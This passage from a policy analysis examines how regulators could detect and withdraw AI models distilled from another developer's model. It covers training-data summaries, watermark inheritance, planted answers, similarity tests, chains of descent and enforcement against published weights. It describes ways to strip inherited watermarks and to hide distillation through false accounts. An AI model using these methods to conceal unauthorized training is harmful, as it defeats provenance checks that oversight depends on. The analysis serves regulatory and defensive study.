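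Many more summaries have appeared since the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. That month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised providers for vague language, including about synthetic data. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believed should have one but didn't. DeepSeek-V4's summary received a D+, one of the lowest grades. Moonshot, which the White House accuses of distilling Anthropic's Fable, was on none of the tracker's lists.

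MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is especially relevant because Anthropic's February allegation attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. The summary was due by M3's release on the EU market, but MiniMax dated it 22 July, seven weeks after the release. MiniMax lists only its own models, including M2.7, as generators of synthetic data. Under "other sources", it says that its suppliers also produce customised synthetic data, but it names no model. The Commission's instructions place data that suppliers generate for a provider in the synthetic-data section, where the provider would have to name any marketed model used to generate them.

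MiniMax may have used no Claude answers for M3. Claude's answers may also have helped train M2.7, which then generated data for M3. In that case MiniMax could truthfully leave Claude out of M3's summary. A reader could normally check by following the link to M2.7's summary, but MiniMax gives no link and the tracker lists no summary for that model.

American developers' disclosures can also be vague. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of training data, but mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them. If any of the third-party models is a general-purpose model on the market, OpenAI should have named it.

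The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and an incorrect summary can lead to a fine. The European Commission says the Office will not check whether specific content went into a model's training. But the Office can demand a provider's internal records, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Records of what went into a training run would be better evidence of descent than any outside test, if the provider kept them and handed them over.

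### Access logs, watermarks and planted answers

Without records from the student model's maker, a regulator would have to rely on the teacher model's developer or on tests of the finished student. The developer's access logs can show who collected the teacher's answers but not which model was trained on them, as in Anthropic's February allegation.

A watermark in the teacher's outputs could provide the missing evidence that another model was trained on them. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each position, and the teacher slightly favours the half labelled green. Ordinary text uses green words about half the time. A model that trains on enough watermarked text picks up a weak version of the teacher's preference.

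Suppose an imitator chooses green words 51% of the time and an unrelated model chooses them 50% of the time. In a sample of n words, the imitator will choose 0.01n more green words on average. The standard deviation of the count is 0.5√n, so the excess is 0.02√n standard deviations. With 10,000 words, that is two standard deviations, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 44 tests. With 62,500 words, it is five, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in three million tests. The calculation assumes that each word gives independent evidence, so the tester has to discard repeated phrases.

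Experiments confirm that watermarks can pass from a model to another trained on its outputs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting training on watermarked text when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a false-alarm chance below one in 100,000. The result applied to models whose weights the tester could examine, so it suits open-weight imitators better than those running on a company's servers.

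A maker that expects a watermark test can defeat it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) eliminated inherited watermarks in two ways. They had another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training to remove the watermark, or they cancelled the student's preference for green words as it generated text. The second method left the benefits of distillation largely intact. Watermark tests are therefore most likely to identify makers who are careless or have no reason to hide, and they can't detect training on answers collected before the developer started watermarking.

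Planted answers might work better against someone using false accounts. A developer could give a suspicious account odd but harmless answers to 20 obscure prompts and later put those prompts to a new model, much as mapmakers add invented streets to expose copying. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, and the matches were independent, the probability of it matching five or more would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Each planted answer would have to appear in the material the account collected, since the experiments with secret triggers showed that models pick up little rare behaviour from ordinary text.

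Planted answers also help to show where the text came from. If the developer gave them to only one account and nobody published them, a match connects the new model to that account. But the developer would be accusing a competitor using secret records that it could have written afterwards. It could address that suspicion by depositing the planted answers with a regulator in advance. It would also have to be sure that the account did not belong to an honest customer, who would be paying for deliberately strange answers.

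### Models that give another model's name

Soon after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT, and many people took this as proof of distillation. DeepSeek later gave another explanation, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes. The company said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those models indirectly.

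This explanation is plausible, since people post chatbot answers in forums, code repositories and articles. But DeepSeek was describing the base model's training, and a company can add a teacher's answers later, when it fine-tunes that model. Output that identifies a model as ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that the model's maker collected ChatGPT's answers. The absence of such output is even weaker evidence that the maker didn't, since a maker can delete the teacher's name from the data or briefly train the model to give a different name.

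Public outputs cause the same difficulty for watermarks. If someone posts a million watermarked answers online and a company's crawler collects them, the company's model may carry the watermark even though the company never had an account with the teacher's developer. The test would correctly show that the model had learned from the teacher, but not whether the company intended it to.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission accepts that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer that cannot recognise another model's outputs in its training data cannot declare or remove them. If any amount of training on a withdrawn model's outputs created a shutdown duty, almost every developer that crawls the web might have that duty without knowing it. A fair rule would need to be limited to outputs that the developer collected deliberately or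 knowingly kept.

### Similar behaviour without descent

Another way to look for imitators is to compare how models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed two measures of whether a modified model has changed enough to count as new. Both compare the model with its own earlier version. A regulator might be tempted to use them for a different purpose, comparing an imitator with its suspected teacher.

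The first measure scores two models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences between their scores. If one model scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the other scores 4, 3, 5 and 3, the distance between them is 1. Two companies could independently build models with identical scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that models with the same four scores may answer individual questions differently.

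Their second measure looks at individual answers to multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, and Goel and colleagues developed it in 2025. Let c_obs be the observed agreement between two models and c_exp the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Then:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose each question has four options and each model is right 70% of the time. If the models were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 9%. By chance, they would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, or 3% of all questions, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

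Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. But two models could have a κ of 0.5 because the second learned from the first, the first from the second, both from a third, or both from the same websites. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Unrelated models are therefore most likely to look related when they are highly capable, and those are the models a regulator would most want to check.

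The training summaries provide an example in ordinary prose. MiniMax and OpenAI describe the websites they crawled in almost identical sentences, both ending with "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals". The wording was almost certainly copied, but the similarity alone cannot show who copied it or from where. MiniMax's document is dated six weeks before OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which might suggest that OpenAI copied MiniMax. But OpenAI has also published summaries for older models, so MiniMax may have copied one of those, or both companies may have used the same source.

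Comparing outputs works better when one model contains another's altered weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a suspected descendant's outputs resembled the original's more closely than unrelated models' outputs did. In tests on more than 600 models, they found 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were descendants. The largest had 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. A regulator could use these flags to decide what to investigate, but could not safely order a shutdown based on one, because up to one in ten is wrong.

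Those descendants came from changes to existing models, such as fine-tuning. In case (b), where an outsider fine-tunes an open-weight base model on a teacher's answers, such a test would be more likely to identify the base model than the teacher. In case (c), where the new model starts from random weights, the test might find nothing.

### Where a chain of models would end

Descent becomes harder to define when a model trained on another model's outputs is used to train a third. Suppose a regulator withdraws model A. Model B got 5% of its training data from A. Model C got 20% of its training data from B and 1% from A's answers on public websites.

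If influence were proportional to data, A would account for another 1% of C through B (5% of 20%), and after a few more steps the share would be tiny. But an ability need not fade in the same way. If B learned from A how to find flaws in software and B's answers demonstrate the skill well, C may learn it as thoroughly from B as it would have from A. If C's maker only asked B to write poems, C might not learn the skill at all.

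A rule worded like the Everalbum order, which covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the company's data, would cover B, C and every model that later learned from either, however many generations removed. Lawmakers could set a cut-off instead.

| Possible cut-off | Would it cover C? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only models trained directly on A's outputs | Yes, because of the 1% from public websites | A maker can put another model in between |
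| At least 5% of the training data | No | A small share can be a very large amount |
| At least 10 billion tokens of A's outputs | Yes, since 1% is 100 billion tokens | Poems count as much as attack code |
| Compute cost above $5 million, as in New York's repealed clause | No, at about $2.7 million | Cost does not reveal how much came from A |
| High measured similarity to A | Depends on the test | Unrelated models may also be similar |

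The cost for C uses the same illustrative chip price as the earlier New York example. The 1% here is larger than the whole collection in the earlier EU example, where 16 million exchanges came to 80 billion tokens. A percentage cut-off would therefore treat a huge collection as trivial if the imitator's maker had enough other data. Yet a maker could build a dangerous model with only a few thousand of A's answers, if they were the right ones.

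The training summary already has a percentage cut-off that would often keep A from being disclosed. If public datasets made up half of C's text, A's answers would be 2% of the public text. This is below the cut-off, so C's maker would not have to name a dataset containing only those answers. If public datasets made up a quarter of C's text, A's answers would be 4% of the public text, and the maker would have to name the dataset but not the model that wrote it.

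Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using cost, compute and the amount and variety of data as simple proxies for how much a modification has changed a model. They set no thresholds because they consider that a policy choice, and they think experiments must first show which of these proxies predict a change in behaviour. Imitators would require the same kind of experiments. Any cut-off for descent will be largely a guess until researchers run them, for example by training a series of models on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of a teacher's outputs and testing each for the ability that concerns the regulator.

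A rule that only decides which models to test first would probably be most workable if it required a direct link to the frontier model and a minimum number of deliberately collected tokens. The maker's own records would show both. Companies could try to avoid the rule by putting another model in between, so it could treat an intermediate model as the maker's own if the maker had arranged for it, much as the training summary covers data that others create on a provider's behalf.

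Such chains are a good argument against a rule that depends on tracing every descendant of a model. By the time a regulator withdraws A, its answers will have reached B, C and the public web, and nobody will be able to follow them all. Some people conclude that regulation is futile, but the argument has less force against a rule based on capability, because a regulator that finds C dangerous can act without knowing that A existed. Also, not every link in a chain passes on the danger, since a model mostly learns what its teacher's answers demonstrate. The argument is strongest once C's weights are public, because then even a regulator that has proved everything it needs may have no one to send an order to.

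### Who could carry out an order

If an imitator runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can switch it off like any other online service. The Commission also needs someone to send the order to. MiniMax lists a company called Nanonoble as the provider of M3 and Prighter as its EU representative. A representative can receive requests and answer questions, but cannot stop the model if the company refuses.

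Italy's action against DeepSeek shows how much a national authority can do against a foreign developer. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, which made the service harder to get. But DeepSeek had already published its models' weights, and the order did not affect copies on other people's computers. The authority acted on privacy grounds, so it did not have to show that DeepSeek had copied another model.

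Other companies that host an imitator can stop running it for customers. This works best for very large models such as Kimi K3. A host that offers the model under its own name is easy to find, but it is harder to find a customer who rents ordinary servers and loads the weights privately, because the host may not know which program is running.

A model repository can take down a model's files. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. It did this under its own policies, without an order, and anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it.

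Repositories can also find exact copies of a file by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if any part of it changes. Storing the weights with fewer digits, or fine-tuning the model for a few minutes, produces files with different hashes. To find those copies, the repository would need a similarity test, which can produce errors.

The AI Act's recall power covers providers, not repositories, but the EU's Digital Services Act might help. National authorities can order hosting services to act against illegal content, and a host can become liable if it knows about such content and does not remove it promptly. The definition of illegal content is broad and includes the sale of unlawful products. Model weights might qualify once the Commission had required their withdrawal, but this reading is untested, and a repository could argue that the Commission's request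 bound only the provider.

Once model weights are public, they can stay available even after individual sites remove them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another without a central website. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies, but people kept sharing them. Meta had not meant to publish those weights, and a maker that deliberately publishes an imitator will have spread it further before any order arrives.

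| Where the imitator runs | Who could stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only on its maker's servers | The maker | Any copies the maker keeps |
| On other companies' services | Each host | Services in countries that ignore the order |
| On a public repository | The repository | Files that people have already downloaded |
| On private machines | Only the person running it | Every copy that its owner chooses to keep |

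Removing an imitator from app stores, repositories and large hosts would still reduce its use, since most businesses would not want to run a withdrawn model and casual users would not know how to run one. But removal might do little to reduce the danger from a model that can help one person make a pathogen. The AI Act does not forbid keeping a copy of a withdrawn model's weights, so a person who had downloaded the imitator could keep running it without breaking the order.
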